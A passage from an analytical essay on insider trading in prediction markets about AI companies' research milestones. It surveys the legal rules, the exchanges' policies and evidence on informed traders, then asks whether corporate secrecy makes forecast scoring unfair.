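Prosecutors and companies have already dealt with similar cases. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't disclose the person's name or trades. Gizmodo adds that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. These positions suggest inside knowledge, but a lucky or well-read outsider could have taken some of them.

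Prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on the company's list of the most searched people of 2025 before it came out (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). He allegedly bet first on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd in the lead. Google said he found the data with a tool open to all employees. If a company tracked its progress towards automated research with a similarly open tool, thousands of people might be able to make the same kind of trade.

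The largest sums so far have little to do with AI research. However, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts on whether an event would happen by a certain date, which is also the form of most questions about automated research. The figure doesn't prove that deadlines attract insiders, since such contracts may simply be common, but the lag example shows why they could. When a question can resolve Yes only because of something that has already happened, insiders have a very large advantage.

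OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop such bets, when wagers on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* advises employers to name prediction markets in their policies, because rules about buying company shares may not cover them.

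The exchanges have tightened their rules too. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that Polymarket changed its rules in March to ban bets based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by people who can influence the outcome. The ban covers both its offshore and American exchanges. Kalshi says it blocks likely insiders from the relevant markets and freezes suspicious accounts before their owners can withdraw profits. Manifold, by contrast, has encouraged insiders to trade.

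American law forbids less than the exchanges' rules do. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that regulators rely on the misappropriation theory, which requires a trader to breach a duty to the source of the information. An employee who secretly trades on her company's research results would probably breach that duty. A company that traded on its own results might not, because the information belongs to it, though it could still be guilty of manipulation if it misled the market. Polymarket and Kalshi would presumably still bar the company from trading, since it controls the announcement.

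The argument for allowing informed trades is that they make prices more accurate. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that 3.14% of Polymarket accounts contributed most of the new information absorbed into prices. They identified 1,950 accounts, or about 0.1% of the total, as candidates for trading on non-public information. So most informed traders need not be insiders, and banning insiders wouldn't leave a market without informed traders.

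An AI company's employees may be the only people who know its secrets. The public could learn more from one employee who moved a prediction market's price from 16% to 45% than from another 50 outsiders reading the same model cards. In May 2023, Manifold had a market on whether a major statement on AI risk would come out that month. Traders without inside evidence pushed the price down to 10%. Within hours, a single user began buying Yes shares, and the statement did come out.

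*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* argues that the law should protect informed trading, because the main social product of a prediction market is the information in its prices. But it would exclude contracts that give participants a reason to influence the outcome. By that standard, a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI looks worse than one on whether independent evaluators will find that AI has automated the company's research, because a few executives can decide to make an announcement.

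Insiders in a prediction market win their money from other traders. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing advocate of these markets, as advising anyone who can't find the fool at a poker table to leave, "because it's you". But if outsiders follow that advice, insiders will have fewer people to trade with and less reason to reveal what they know through the price.

Allowing insiders to trade also doesn't help the adjudicator. A jump in the price may be a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that a company has automated its research. Resolving a question on its own price would bring back the problems of scoring forecasts without verified outcomes.

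### Does secrecy make these questions unfair?

When forecasters are scored on facts that only a company's employees know, the unfairness among outsiders is limited if the criteria make clear that the public must be able to establish the milestone. Everyone has to guess the same d, and a forecaster who expects secrecy can answer 16.4% instead of 30%. Forecasters who rely on the question's title or bet against insiders are most likely to be disadvantaged. A forecaster may also do well by knowing more about press offices than about AI, which isn't exactly unfair, but most readers don't want the score to measure that.

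The opposing view is that companies have strong reasons to announce their success, so d should be high. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned a culture of boasting and the need for investment. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Automating AI Research* that AI companies openly describe automated research as a goal. He gives a better than 60% chance that AI that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028, and he says he based this forecast on public information. If someone in his position can rely on public evidence, outsiders may be better informed than they fear.

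However, that evidence is mostly about what AI can do, and less about how a particular company does its research. Benchmarks can support a forecast that AI will be able to build its successor, but they can't show that a laboratory has let it do so.

The reasons to announce also seem strongest for modest milestones. OpenAI had set a public date for its research intern, so it had a strong reason to report success. A company that had fully automated its research would have much more to lose by alerting its rivals. It might also fear government intervention. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that "the FBI would raid them". Full automation may therefore stay secret even though the intern was made public. With f at 2%, a price of 16.4% implies a 15% chance of the milestone if d is 95%, but a 30% chance if d is 50%.

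A long delay seems more likely than permanent secrecy. Employees change jobs, rivals make the same discoveries, and a company that had automated its research would eventually want to sell better products than its competitors'. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. If that happened, a question that closed on the day of its deadline would resolve No. A question that accepted evidence for another year or two would have a good chance of resolving correctly, though the answer would then be less useful as a warning.
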